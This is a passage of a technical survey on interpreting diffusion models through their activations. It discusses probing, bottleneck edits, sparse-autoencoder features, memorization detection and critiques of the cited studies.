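Tied weights would make a one-layer network unusually easy to interpret. Each activation would show how strongly the input matches a pattern, and the unit would add that pattern to the output or subtract it. Ordinary U-Nets and transformers have many layers and untied weights, so the pattern that activates a unit may differ completely from the change the unit makes to the image.

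## What can be read from activations

The score doesn't determine which patterns a hidden unit responds to, so researchers have to examine the activations. They add noise to a picture, run the network once, save one layer's activations and compare them with what the picture shows. This takes little compute and leaves the network unchanged, but the result depends on the layer, the noise level and any other input, such as a prompt.

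### A denoiser trained without labels or text

Stable Diffusion learned from captioned images, so a category found in its activations may have come from the captions. One experiment ruled this out by using a U-Net trained only to remove noise from 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The network had about 13 million parameters and used convolutions but no attention. It was given no class labels, text or noise level.

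The bottleneck in this study has 512 channels on an 8 by 8 grid. Averaging each channel over its 64 positions gives 512 numbers, which serve as a code for the picture. The picture has 12,288 colour values, 24 times as many.

Each picture activates only 20 to 30 per cent of the channels, or roughly 100 to 150. The researchers counted a channel as responding to a picture if its value exceeded the largest value that channel reached on noise-free pictures. A noise-free picture needs no correction, so its code would ideally be zero, but in practice the channels keep small values.

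Many channels are selective, meaning that they respond to a particular pattern and stay near zero for most of the dataset. The pictures that activate a selective channel most strongly clearly resemble each other. Other channels, called common channels, respond to most pictures. They have larger values on average, respond to a wider range of frequencies and orientations, and change least with the noise level. The researchers suggest that common channels represent shared properties such as brightness and overall layout, but they found these channels harder to interpret.

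The code stays fairly stable over a range of noise levels but drops to zero when the noise is very small, so it is not a fixed description of the picture. This fits the earlier calculations, in which an ideal denoiser needed the least context when there was little noise.

### Rebuilding pictures from the code

The researchers generated new pictures from the 512 numbers to find out what those numbers determine. Their sampler starts from noise and alternates between adjusting the sample to match the bottleneck averages of a target picture and taking an ordinary denoising step. The starting noise varies from run to run, so whatever all the results share must come from the 512 numbers or from what the network has learned about photographs in general.

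The results looked like the target. Large patterns appeared in the same places, though fine details moved, even though averaging a channel over all positions discards where it was active. A likely explanation is that the channels themselves depend on position. Each bottleneck unit can respond to the entire image and to the zero padding around it, so one channel could respond to a dark area at the top and another to a dark area at the bottom.

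This sampler intervenes in generation, so it can show that the decoder responds to these channels, which a purely observational study could not. From the same noise, a single pass gave a very different output when the code matched the target's.

### Code distance and divergence

Each code gives rise to a whole distribution of reconstructed pictures. The researchers compared the distributions for pairs of codes using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up in both directions. They could calculate it from scores, because for two densities p and q

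KL(p ‖ q) = ∫ E‖∇log p_σ(y) − ∇log q_σ(y)‖² σ dσ.

Here p_σ and q_σ are the densities after adding noise at level σ, the average is over noisy samples from p, and the integral covers all noise levels. For example, the scores of two Gaussians with variance 1 and means 0 and 2 differ by 2/(1 + σ²) at every point. The integral of 4σ/(1 + σ²)² is then 2, which matches the divergence given by the standard formula.

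For randomly chosen pairs, the two-way divergence was roughly proportional to the squared distance between the codes, and the ratio of the two varied by at most a factor of 2.9. If the codes in one pair are twice as far apart as those in another, their divergence is between 1.4 and 11.6 times as large. Distance between codes is therefore a rough guide to how much the reconstructions differ.

The score alone does not guarantee this, because rescaling the channels could change the distances without changing the output. The test also partly checks the code against itself, since the same code guided the reconstructions. Random ImageNet pairs nearly always show unrelated things, so the result is less informative about the ordering of close neighbours.

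The researchers judged close neighbours by looking at them. The pictures with codes most similar to that of a butterfly were mostly other butterflies, and the nearest neighbours of a tray of food showed collections of similar objects. Neighbours chosen by comparing pixels were much less alike.

### Scenes more than objects

The researchers also grouped the codes with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres and moves each centre to the mean of its points. Pictures in a group tended to share a layout and certain textures, which the researchers call "the gist of the scene". One group contained athletes and dogs on grass, and another contained sea creatures against a blue background. The groups separated dogs by pose rather than breed, and cars by orientation rather than make.

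In a sample of 100 pairs of groups, the centres were always more than two standard deviations apart, while ImageNet's own classes overlapped much more. This comparison is weaker than it appears, because k-means chooses groups that are compact in the code, and the people who defined the classes did not. K-means would pass the same test on data with no groups, since splitting a single bell curve down the middle gives two halves with centres 2.6 standard deviations apart.

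A better argument is that when the researchers started the algorithm from the centres of the ImageNet classes, it moved away from them and again ended with groups that shared a gist. Class is evidently not the main thing that distinguishes these codes. The researchers conclude that object identity is not the kind of pattern that helps compute the score. This goes further than the evidence, which covers only one layer, averaged over positions. Information about objects could lie in other layers or in the arrangement that the averaging removes.

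### What a successful probe establishes

Clustering finds whatever varies most, whereas a probe tests for one property that the researcher chose in advance. A probe is a small model trained on activations paired with labels for that property, and its accuracy on new pictures measures how well the activations predict the label.

A probe may recover information that the network never uses. In Liu and colleagues' 400-pixel example, the sum of all the noisy pixels reveals the class. A denoiser that uses only a small patch around each pixel never computes this sum. But its first layer may hold the pixel values, and a linear probe that reads the entire layer can add them up to recover the class.

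If the network gets no prompt or label, its layers can't contain more information about the class than the noisy input picture, but they can make that information easier to extract. Probe results are therefore most informative when compared with results from the same probe on the noisy picture, on another layer, or on an untrained network of the same design. If a linear probe does much better on the trained layer than on all of these, training has put the information in a form that is easier to extract, but this doesn't show whether later layers use it in that form.

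The size of the probe also matters, because a large probe may itself compute the property from information that a linear probe couldn't combine. A probe's failure is equally hard to interpret, since the two-pixel example showed that a network can depend on a class that no linear readout finds.

### Layers and noise levels

The first systematic results came from segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel with the object or part it belongs to. In *Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models*, Baranchuk, Rubachev and colleagues (2021) remarked that it was not obvious why a network trained to remove noise should hold information about objects and their parts. They recorded the activations of 18 decoder blocks in U-Nets trained without labels on images of horses or faces. For each block and timestep, they trained a small network on 20 labelled images and tested it on 20 others.

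Blocks in the middle of the decoder gave the best results at every timestep. Deeper blocks, closer to the bottleneck, were better for large objects, and shallower blocks were better for small ones. Activations from the noisy early stage of generation were nearly useless, and as the noise fell, large objects became readable before small ones. Part of this change over time is due to the noise itself, which at high levels hides small details such as a horse's ear from any method. Differences between blocks at the same timestep are more informative about the network, since all the blocks work on the same noisy picture.

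Baranchuk and colleagues combined activations from five blocks at three timesteps into 8,448 numbers per pixel. With 30 labelled horse pictures for training, they reached a mean overlap of 65.0 per cent between predicted and true regions. A masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing patches, reached 63.4 per cent on the same task. On faces the two were practically equal, at 59.1 and 58.8 per cent. Both models had been trained on the same unlabelled pictures, so denoising produced features about as good as those from a method designed to learn them.

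*Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2024) compares layers, timesteps and architectures using whole-image labels. Its classifier has four convolutional layers and about 40 million parameters, which is large for a probe. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in recognizing breeds in the Oxford-IIIT Pet photographs. The images are almost clean at timestep 25 and noisier at timestep 200.

| Model and layer | Timestep 25 | Timestep 200 |
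|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, bottleneck | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, second decoder block | 88.6% | 86.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, bottleneck | 56.8% | 56.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, second decoder block | 84.7% | 81.8% |
| DeepFloyd-IF (works on pixels), bottleneck | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| DeepFloyd-IF, second decoder block | 84.1% | 76.1% |
| Diffusion transformer, block 10 | 87.5% | 80.9% |
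| Diffusion transformer, block 14 | 88.6% | 83.0% |

In all three U-Nets, the second decoder block performs much better than the bottleneck, which agrees with the segmentation results. The choice of layer can matter more than the size of the classifier. An earlier group fed bottleneck activations from Stable Diffusion 2.0 into a 520-million-parameter network and identified 35 per cent of aircraft models correctly. Kim and colleagues reached 65 per cent using activations from the second decoder block of version 1.5.

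The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders on activations averaged over positions. Each autoencoder represents a picture with 32 active features from a large dictionary. Bottleneck features tended to group photographs in which the animal had a similar position against the background, while features from the second decoder block often grouped photographs of one breed. The bottleneck result resembles the grouping by gist in the unconditional denoiser, even though the networks differ in size, data and training. The researchers did not see grouping by position in the diffusion transformer.

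The numbers behind the pet features are less convincing than the sample pictures. For each feature, Kim and colleagues took the ten photographs that activate it most strongly and calculated the standard deviation of their class labels. This treats labels as numbers, so mixing breeds 1 and 2 raises the score much less than mixing breeds 1 and 37. Ten random photographs from 37 equally common breeds would score about 10. Features in the second decoder block averaged 8.6 and those in the bottleneck 9.5. A minority of features may be specific to a breed, but the average feature is not far from chance. The measure separates the layers better on Caltech-101, a dataset of about a hundred kinds of object, where the bottleneck averaged 9.4 and the second decoder block 21.3.

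The best noise level also depended on the task. The features were purest at timestep 25 for pet breeds and at timestep 200 for Caltech-101, so some noise helped there.

Li, Zhang and colleagues explain why adding noise can improve probe accuracy in *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling*. In their model of the data, each class varies strongly along a few directions of its own, with variance 1, and only slightly along the directions that belong to other classes, with variance δ². Once the class is clear, the ideal denoiser multiplies the first kind of variation by 1/(1 + σ²) and the second by δ²/(δ² + σ²). With δ = 0.2, these factors are 0.96 and 0.50 at σ = 0.2, and 0.50 and 0.04 at σ = 1. More noise therefore removes a larger proportion of the distracting detail than of the variation that identifies the class. At still higher noise, the denoiser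 can no longer distinguish the classes, and the advantage disappears. Probe accuracy should therefore peak at an intermediate noise level, and they found such peaks on CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet.

The model may also explain why pet breeds are different. It assumes that fine detail is irrelevant to the class, which is reasonable for telling a ship from an elephant. But similar breeds may differ mainly in fine detail, such as coat texture, which noise destroys first.

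This theory explains little that is specific to hidden layers. In Li and colleagues' model, the denoised image is an orthonormal transformation of the activations, so a linear probe could get the same information from the output. The peak follows from what a good denoiser computes, wherever it stores the result.

### What prompts and labels add

The prompt given to a text-to-image network often contains the answer that a probe is trained to predict. If the prompt includes "Samoyed", cross-attention copies information about that word into the image activations, and a probe for the breed may only be recovering information from the prompt. Kim and colleagues therefore used an empty prompt by default. When they separately tested prompts that another model, CLIP, had inferred from each picture, accuracy rose from 88.7 to 91.0 per cent on pets but fell from 65.1 to 65.0 per cent on aircraft. They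 are not sure why the results differed, but suggest that names of aircraft models may be rare in training captions.

Even when a network is tested with an empty prompt, its weights still come from training on captions that named the objects. Predicting noise well for the prompt "a Samoyed in snow" may require a representation of Samoyeds that denoising alone would never have produced. Similarly, Peebles and Xie trained their diffusion transformer with ImageNet class labels, many of which are dog breeds, so its strong result on pets is weak evidence about what learning a score function alone produces.

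The unconditional denoiser and the U-Nets of Baranchuk and colleagues were trained without text, so they show that information about layout, objects and their parts can appear in activations without it. Measuring how much of the breed information in Stable Diffusion comes from its captions would require training the same network on the same pictures with and without text.

Transfer tests also can't separate what came from captions from what came from denoising. Kim and colleagues gave a language model that answers questions about pictures both CLIP features and activations from Stable Diffusion's second decoder block. Adding the activations from timestep 25 raised the score on one benchmark from 56.6 to 59.9, but adding those from timestep 200 raised it only to 56.8. The activations clearly contain something that CLIP's features lack.

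### Activations for copied images

A network's activations may change when it goes from learning the population to copying its training set. Li and colleagues trained U-Nets on subsets of CIFAR-10 containing between 256 and 32,768 images. Probe accuracy peaked at an intermediate noise level when the subsets were large, but as they got smaller the peak faded and accuracy fell as noise increased.

Small subsets might produce worse features for reasons unrelated to copying, so a second experiment kept the data fixed at 4,096 pictures and followed one network through training. Early on, the curve had a peak and the network made new pictures. Later the peak disappeared, and the network began to reproduce training pictures. Li and colleagues propose probe accuracy as a signal for when to stop training. They add that the best probe accuracy moved in the opposite direction to FID. But Marion and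 Wu saw FID fall again later in training while networks were copying, so FID is an unreliable guide here and the two measures may diverge.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, look at the activations themselves. Their theory concerns a denoiser with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no added constants. They prove that, if there are at least as many units as training pictures, the training loss has a local minimum at which each unit stores one picture. For a training picture x of length ‖x‖, and with negligible weight decay, the unit's input and output weights are both r times x, where

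r² = 1/(‖x‖² + σ²).

Consider the case where one unit has memorized a training picture x, with ‖x‖ = 10 and noise level σ = 1. A noisy version of x gives that unit an activation of about 9.95, and the unit outputs 0.99 times x. All the other units stay at zero. Zhang and colleagues call this representation spiky. A small network trained on many pictures has another local minimum, where a group of units shares the main directions of variation in a cluster of pictures. A new picture from that cluster then activates many units moderately, which they call a balanced representation. Repeated pictures can get their own units while the rest of the network generalizes.

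The proof requires the angle between any two stored pictures, measured from the origin, to exceed 90 degrees. In d dimensions, at most d + 1 pictures can satisfy this, which is 3,073 for small colour pictures. Zhang and colleagues report that the pattern also appears in less restricted experiments. They also acknowledge that other minima exist. Splitting one unit into several spreads out the spike without changing the output, so copying alone doesn't guarantee a spike. They attribute the spikes seen in practice to the tendency of common training algorithms to find sparse solutions.

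They tested the idea on three trained models, using the standard deviation of a layer's activations to measure spikiness. The table shows how well this measure distinguishes copied pictures from new ones, using two metrics. The first is the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen new picture. The second is the share of copies detected at a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of new pictures.

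| Model | Copy ranked above new picture | Copies detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.987 | 96% |
| Diffusion transformer on ImageNet | 0.995 | 91% |
| EDM (a pixel model) on CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 98% |

On Stable Diffusion, the new detector works without the prompt and matches the best earlier method, which needs it. On CIFAR-10, it does much better than the earlier prompt-free method (0.998 against 0.713). The tests used equal numbers of copies and new pictures. If only one picture in a thousand were a copy, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about ten false alarms for each copy found.

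The detector works well, but it may not work for the reason the theory gives. Standard deviation is not very sensitive to how concentrated a representation is. In a layer of 100 units, a single nonzero activation of 9.95 gives a standard deviation of 0.99, and spreading the same total of squares evenly over 25 units lowers it only to 0.86. Copied pictures may also have larger activations overall, or may differ in content from new ones, since heavily duplicated pictures on the web are not a random sample. To isolate the effect of copying, researchers could run the same pictures through two networks of the same design, only one of which had memorized them.

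### Diffusion models of another network's activations

Diffusion models can also learn from another network's activations. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained denoisers on a billion activation vectors from a middle layer of Llama, a family of language models. Each vector comes from one token of text. The denoisers have between 0.5 and 3.4 billion parameters and use no convolutions, attention or labels. The locality and equivariance that may shape an image network's activations do not apply here.

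To test whether single units isolate concepts, Luo and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an athlete plays baseball. For each question, they searched for the unit that best predicts the answer and tested it on new examples. The table gives the average probability that a random "yes" example ranks above a random "no" example, where chance is 0.5.

| Where the single number comes from | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
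|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Raw layer output | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama's own hidden units | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Units of the diffusion model | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The diffusion model receives only a noisy copy of Llama's activations, so it can't add information about the questions. It improves the format by gathering into one unit information that Llama spreads over several. Some units are very specific. The best one for baseball scores 0.99, and the text that activates it most strongly is about baseball. The best unit for contradiction between two sentences scores only 0.74 and seems to respond to expressions of disagreement in general.

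These scores rise as the training loss falls. The loss approaches a floor of 0.52, and each 60-fold increase in computation halves the remaining gap. Part of the improvement in the probes could come from having more units to choose from, because the scaling test took one candidate from each layer, giving a 24-layer model eight times as many candidates as a three-layer one. But the curves had not levelled off for any model size, and more training doesn't add candidates. This is the best evidence so far that learning a score more accurately makes individual units easier to interpret, though it comes from the activations of language models, not images.

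### Activations that do not describe the picture

Some of the information that is easiest to read from activations, such as position in a layer's grid, has little to do with the content of the image. In *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies*, Loos and Linhardt (2025) studied three versions of Stable Diffusion with an empty prompt and little noise, using 500 ImageNet photographs from five classes. They trained a linear probe to predict each grid position from the vector of activations there. In version 1.5, the probe was right over 90 per cent of the time in the layers around the bottleneck. The task is easier in these layers because their grids are coarser, but the probe was still more accurate there than in other layers when it had to predict equally coarse positions in both.

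Vectors at the corners were also unusually similar to each other, even between unrelated pictures. To exclude the effect of content, Loos and Linhardt compared the same image regions when they lay at the edge of the input and when they didn't. In several layers, the regions' vectors were more similar to each other when the regions were at the corners. The results for the rest of the border were inconclusive.

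The third anomaly consists of small patches, usually 2 by 2 positions, with very large activations that resemble each other. They appeared in about a quarter of the pictures in version 1.5. Within one picture they stayed in the same place across layers, but they moved when the picture, timestep or model changed. Loos and Linhardt found them in the second decoder block, the same block where Kim and colleagues found the most information about breeds.

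A researcher who matches parts of two pictures by comparing activations could therefore match two left-hand corners instead of two ears. The anomalies may still be useful to the network. A denoiser may need information about position, and Loos and Linhardt suggest that the large patches might store information about the picture as a whole. They don't settle what causes the anomalies or what role they play in generation.

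Diffusion transformers also have very large activations, but in a different layout. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025) found that they occupy the same few channels in every image token and vary little between tokens, so they hold little local information. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that their size depends mainly on the timestep and hardly at all on the text. Yet *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) describes the same kind of channel as the main carrier of semantic information, and *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) links massive activations to fine detail.

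These descriptions do not strictly contradict each other. A channel that is nearly constant within one picture can still differ between pictures, and a small variation matters if the next layer multiplies it by a large weight. An activation's size and variance are not enough to choose between the descriptions, because neither measures what the later layers do with the activation.

The size of an activation can be a misleading guide to how much information it carries. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) probed registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the picture. Probes predicted the image class with about 90 per cent accuracy from some registers, about 40 per cent from others and only 2 per cent from some. The registers with the largest activations gave the worst predictions.

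## What happens when activations are changed

To find out what later layers do with an activation, researchers change it while the network is generating a picture and compare the result with an unchanged run. If both runs start from the same noise and use a deterministic sampler, any difference comes from the change. The first experiments of this kind added a vector to the bottleneck of a U-Net. Later ones use sparse autoencoders to change one feature at a time, sometimes in only part of the picture.

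### Editing pictures through the bottleneck

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, looked for a shift in a U-Net's bottleneck activations that would add a chosen attribute, such as a smile, to the picture. They used existing U-Nets for faces, dogs, churches and bedrooms and left the weights unchanged. To find the shift, they used CLIP, a separately trained model that represents pictures and text as vectors in one shared space. They trained the shift to move the edited picture, in CLIP's space, in the direction from "face" to "smiling face", with a penalty that kept the rest of the picture close to the original. In most experiments, a small auxiliary network computed the shift from the current activations and the timestep. Training this network used 1,000 pictures and took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards.

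A shift optimized to make one face smile also made other faces smile. Scaling the shift made the smile stronger or weaker, and reversing its sign reversed the effect, although training had used only the positive direction. Adding the shifts for several attributes produced a face with all of them. Kwon and colleagues also averaged the shift over 20 faces, and then over all the timesteps at which they applied it, and the edited pictures barely changed. Shifts in the noise prediction had none of these properties, and one optimized for a single face distorted the others.

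The evidence for these properties is mostly example pictures. In a survey, 80 people compared the edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each attribute. They preferred the bottleneck edits 95 per cent of the time for ordinary facial attributes and 63 per cent of the time for attributes absent from the training photographs. The edits seldom changed the overall style or objects around the main subject. They also had more side effects than the examples suggest. In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) scaled the smile shift between −2 and 2 times its normal size and found that it also changed identity, hairstyle and gender.

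Other researchers doubt that the bottleneck is a single space across timesteps. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) treats each timestep as having its own latent space, because the internal states change at every step. *SCALEX* (2025) describes the activations as noisy and highly dependent on the timestep, and takes its directions from a fast variant of the model that estimates the final image in one pass. By contrast, *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that pictures in the styles of different artists form separate clusters in h-space at four noise levels. But the direction from one cluster to another could still change between timesteps, in which case a shift found at one timestep would fail at another. The averaged shift of Kwon and colleagues is a more direct test, since the same vector worked at every timestep where they applied it, although they applied it only in the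 early part of generation.

### Why the sampler used two noise predictions

Each step of the deterministic sampler has two parts. With y = x + σε, the sampler first estimates the clean image by subtracting the predicted noise ε̂, then adds the same prediction back at the lower noise level σ′:

new y = (y − σε̂) + σ′ε̂.

If an edit changes the noise prediction by δ, the first part changes by −σδ and the second by +σ′δ. These changes nearly cancel, leaving −(σ − σ′)δ. Kwon and colleagues therefore used the edited prediction in the first part and the original prediction in the second, which keeps the whole −σδ. In a step from σ = 1 to σ′ = 0.98, this makes the effect 50 times as large. It requires running the network twice per step, once with the shift and once without. They called the method an asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp. Later editing methods such as *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable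 Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) and *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) build on it.

A symmetric edit can change the final picture because its small effects can add up over many sampling steps. Kwon and colleagues prove that the leftover from such an edit is negligible in any one step and conclude that the final picture can't change, but a sampler with smaller steps also takes more of them. For example, if the data are Gaussian with variance 1 and we add 0.1 to every noise prediction from σ = 160 down to zero, the final value moves by almost 0.6 in the exact solution of the probability flow, which is more than half a standard deviation.

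The experiments agree with the arithmetic. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) puts the shift into both parts of the step and still makes semantic edits, with one network pass per step. It finds that the asymmetric version amplifies an edit but isn't necessary for it.

In the asymmetric version, the strength of an edit also depends on the number of steps, because each step contributes −σδ regardless of its length. Kwon and colleagues trained with 40 steps and generated pictures with 1,000, so they had to divide the shift by 25.

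### Finding directions without a text description

To find directions that did not depend on CLIP, Haas and colleagues generated many faces with a model trained on CelebA, recorded the bottleneck activations at every timestep and computed their principal components. Shifting the activations along some of the leading components changed the pose, gender, age or smile of a face. Random shifts of the same size made only minor changes, and larger random shifts ruined the picture. Activations already vary along the principal components during ordinary generation, so a moderate shift along one should keep the network closer to states it normally reaches than an optimized shift would.

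They also swapped the complete bottleneck activations of two faces at every step, while each face kept its own starting noise and fresh noise. High-level features such as gender moved with the activations, but the background stayed, so information about the background must have reached the output through the skip connections. This is the most natural of the h-space interventions because the network itself produced both sets of activations, although it would not normally combine one picture's activations with another picture's encoder outputs.

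Moving along principal components mostly changed the whole face. For local edits, Haas and colleagues used the Jacobian of the noise prediction with respect to the bottleneck. Its leading singular vectors are the bottleneck directions that change the prediction most for a given picture. Moving along these directions opened or closed the eyes and mouth, or raised the eyebrows, and a direction found in one face had a similar effect on others.

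Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, studied the other half of the path, from the noisy image to the bottleneck. They looked for the small changes to the noisy image that alter the bottleneck most, then edited the noisy image itself along those directions. At the first timestep, the strongest directions for different pictures were similar enough to average into shared directions. Later in generation, the directions became more equal in how strongly they affected the bottleneck, and shared directions were hard to define. Edits at early timesteps changed coarse attributes, and edits at later ones changed fine detail.

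The product of the two Jacobians gives the bottleneck's share of the network's response to its input. The full response also includes the skip connections, and for an ideal denoiser it equals a covariance divided by σ². Either Jacobian can be misleading on its own. A bottleneck unit that responds to the image with a slope of 10 but affects the output with a slope of 0.01 contributes only 0.1. Park and colleagues' method would rank it above a unit with slopes of 1 and 1, which contributes 1. The method of Haas and colleagues can instead pick a direction that strongly affects the output but that ordinary pictures hardly ever activate.

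### Edits the network would not make by itself

A direction can edit pictures reliably even if the network doesn't use it in ordinary generation. The best evidence comes from Kwon and colleagues' edits that went beyond the training data. Their model of celebrity portraits produced Neanderthals and characters in the style of Pixar films, and their model of churches produced factories. The training photographs included none of these, so training is unlikely to have produced features for them. The search found a change in the bottleneck that the decoder turns into images that score well under CLIP. A smile direction from the same search may match something the network uses to draw smiles, but a successful edit doesn't establish that.

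CLIP also organizes pictures differently from a diffusion model. *ELROND* (2026) reports an experiment that moved in a straight line between two text inputs of a diffusion model and tracked the generated pictures in CLIP's space. Across 700 sequences, the paths were strongly curved. Directions that are perpendicular or evenly spaced for CLIP are therefore not necessarily so for the diffusion model.

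The score gives a stricter standard for an edit. To sample only pictures with an attribute c, a sampler has to follow the conditional score, which by Bayes' rule is

∇log p(y|c) = ∇log p(y) + ∇log p(c|y).

The last term is the exact correction that an ideal edit would make to the score, and it depends strongly on the current picture. In the two-point example at σ = 0.5, with +1 as the attribute, the correction is 7.86 at y = −0.5, where the attribute is almost certainly absent, and only 0.14 at y = 0.5, where it is almost certainly present. Adding a constant to the score would make the same correction in both cases. A constant shift in the bottleneck can do better, because the decoder also receives the skip connections, so the shift's effect can vary with the picture. Good-looking edited faces don't show that the shift comes close to the ideal correction, since an edit that makes every face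 smile may still produce the wrong distribution of smiling faces.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

Shifts in the bottleneck usually change many activations at once, and researchers have to choose an attribute before they can search for its shift. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a dictionary of candidate features from the activations alone. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained SAEs on activations from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated images from 200,000 captions and recorded what each of three attention blocks, one at the bottleneck and one on either side of it, added to its input. The bottleneck has 8 by 8 positions with 1,280 numbers each. The SAE treats each position as a separate example, so one image supplies 64 training vectors.

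For a vector h at one position, the SAE computes

code z = TopK(ReLU(E(h − b))), reconstruction = Dz + b,

where training sets the matrices E and D and the vector b. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Tinaz and colleagues used 5,120 features, of which 10 or 20 could be active at one position. Each column of D is a feature's vector, which says what the feature adds to the activations when it is on.

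The training loss is the squared distance between h and its reconstruction, plus a small auxiliary term. This term trains features that have stopped activating to reconstruct the remaining error, so that less of the dictionary goes unused.

He and colleagues instead enforce sparsity with an L1 penalty, which adds a constant times the sum of the code's values to the loss. This makes weak features drop to zero but also shrinks the strong ones. If a feature's vector has length 1 and its true strength is 5, a penalty of 2z makes the loss (5 − z)² + 2z, which is smallest at z = 4. TopK doesn't shrink strong features, but it allows the same number of active features for a blank patch of sky as for a crowded street. Tinaz and colleagues found some features that fire only at corners or edges, whatever the picture shows, and suspect that the SAE uses them to reach that fixed number.

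To amplify feature c during sampling, a program adds a multiple of the feature's vector f, which is column c of D, to the activations, giving h + βf. To remove the feature, it subtracts the feature's actual contribution, giving h − z_c f. Both edits change the original activations instead of replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction, so they keep what the SAE fails to capture. With 20 active features, Tinaz and colleagues' SAEs explained between 57 and 63 per cent of the variance in the prompted network's bottleneck, so replacing h would have discarded more than a third of it.

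### Predicting the layout at the first step

Tinaz and colleagues first asked how early the activations show where objects will appear. To label the features, they generated pictures from 40,000 captions and used automatic tools to name and outline the objects in each one. A feature received an object's name if the area where it was active overlapped the object's outline enough. They measured overlap as the shared area divided by the combined area (intersection over union, or IoU), with a threshold of 0.5.

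For each of 5,000 new captions, they took the most active features at each position and turned their labels into word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for related words. They predicted that an object would appear wherever these vectors were similar to the vector for its name. At the first of 50 sampling steps, predictions from bottleneck features matched the outlines of objects in the finished picture with an average IoU of about 0.26. The network's input at that step is pure noise, and the bottleneck features are computed before its first pass is complete. The clean image it estimates at the end of that pass contains nothing a person could recognize.

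An IoU of 0.26 is a rough match, which two outlines of equal size reach when they share about 41 per cent of their area. Some of that overlap would come from common composition, since skies are usually at the top and the main subject is often in the middle, and a guess based only on the caption would also score above zero. Noise can predict a layout because, with a deterministic sampler, the starting noise and the prompt determine the whole picture. The finding is that features near the middle of the network already represent part of that picture in a form that matches object labels.

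The predictions improved until about halfway through generation and then levelled off. Tinaz and colleagues attribute some of this to their automatic outlines, which by the end were often less accurate than the predictions. The features also became more specific. Halfway through, the predicted outline of a church covered the whole building, but at the last step it left out the doors and windows, presumably because other features now represented them. The decoder block gave the best outlines and the bottleneck the worst, which fits the bottleneck's coarser grid. When the network ran without the prompt, its features predicted the layout less well, so part of the early signal depends on the text.

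### Moving objects and changing style

To test whether the features affect the picture, Tinaz and colleagues changed activations in the bottleneck during one of three stages. Time runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture), and the stages are early (1 to 0.6), middle (0.6 to 0.2) and late (0.2 to 0). In one experiment, they tried to confine each of ten objects, such as a bee, a book and a car, to a chosen quarter of the picture by amplifying the object's features there and suppressing them elsewhere. They then used a separate model to find the object's centre in each resulting picture.

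In the other experiment, they amplified one feature at every position to make the picture look like, for example, a cartoon, a beach or a painting. They counted an edit as a success if the picture moved closer to the feature's labels according to CLIP. The last row of the table gives LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, between the original and edited pictures in the style experiment.

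| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object centred in the chosen quarter (chance is 25%) | 80% | 35% | 23% |
| Picture closer to the intended style | 69% | 93% | 78% |
| Average rise in CLIP similarity | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Visible change to the picture (LPIPS) | 0.653 | 0.385 | 0.114 |

Early interventions could move objects, but early style edits mostly rearranged the scene. In the middle stage, style edits worked and left the objects in place. An attempt to move a large book at that stage left it where it was and turned a tea cup in the target area into a second book. Late interventions changed only small textures. Late style edits raised the CLIP similarity 78 per cent of the time, but the average rise was tiny, and random changes to the similarity would raise it half the time.

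Layout was therefore easiest to change at the first step, when 80 per cent of the moves succeeded even though the features predicted outlines poorly. By the middle stage, the predictions were near their best, but most moves failed. A probe that predicts layout accurately from late activations is detecting a layout that is already hard to change.

In the two-point example, a sampler at y = 0.5 when σ = 2 is heading for +1, and a push of just over 0.5, a quarter of the noise level, sends it to −1 instead. By σ = 0.2 the same path has reached about 0.81, so reversing it takes a push of more than 0.81, about four times the noise level. This calculation involves no hidden layer, so part of the difference between early and late edits comes from the score itself and would appear in any good denoiser.

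Differences in edit strength and stage length make the percentages harder to compare. The strength setting for moving objects was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the late stage, so the middle edits were weaker as well as later. The late stage was also half as long as the others. Tinaz and colleagues say that early edits needed great strength because information leaks past the bottleneck through the skip connections and through the unprompted pass used in classifier-free guidance. But in their printed formula, the strength multiplies the length of the SAE's whole code at that position, so a setting of 4,000 would add features thousands of times stronger than anything the network produces there. The edit shows that these vectors can control layout, but it's weaker evidence that they do so at their normal size.

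Their formula for suppression has a similar problem. They describe it as setting the object's features to zero outside the target area, but it subtracts one copy of each feature's vector there, whether or not the feature is active. Where a feature was already off, the subtraction makes its contribution negative.

### What a feature's label leaves out

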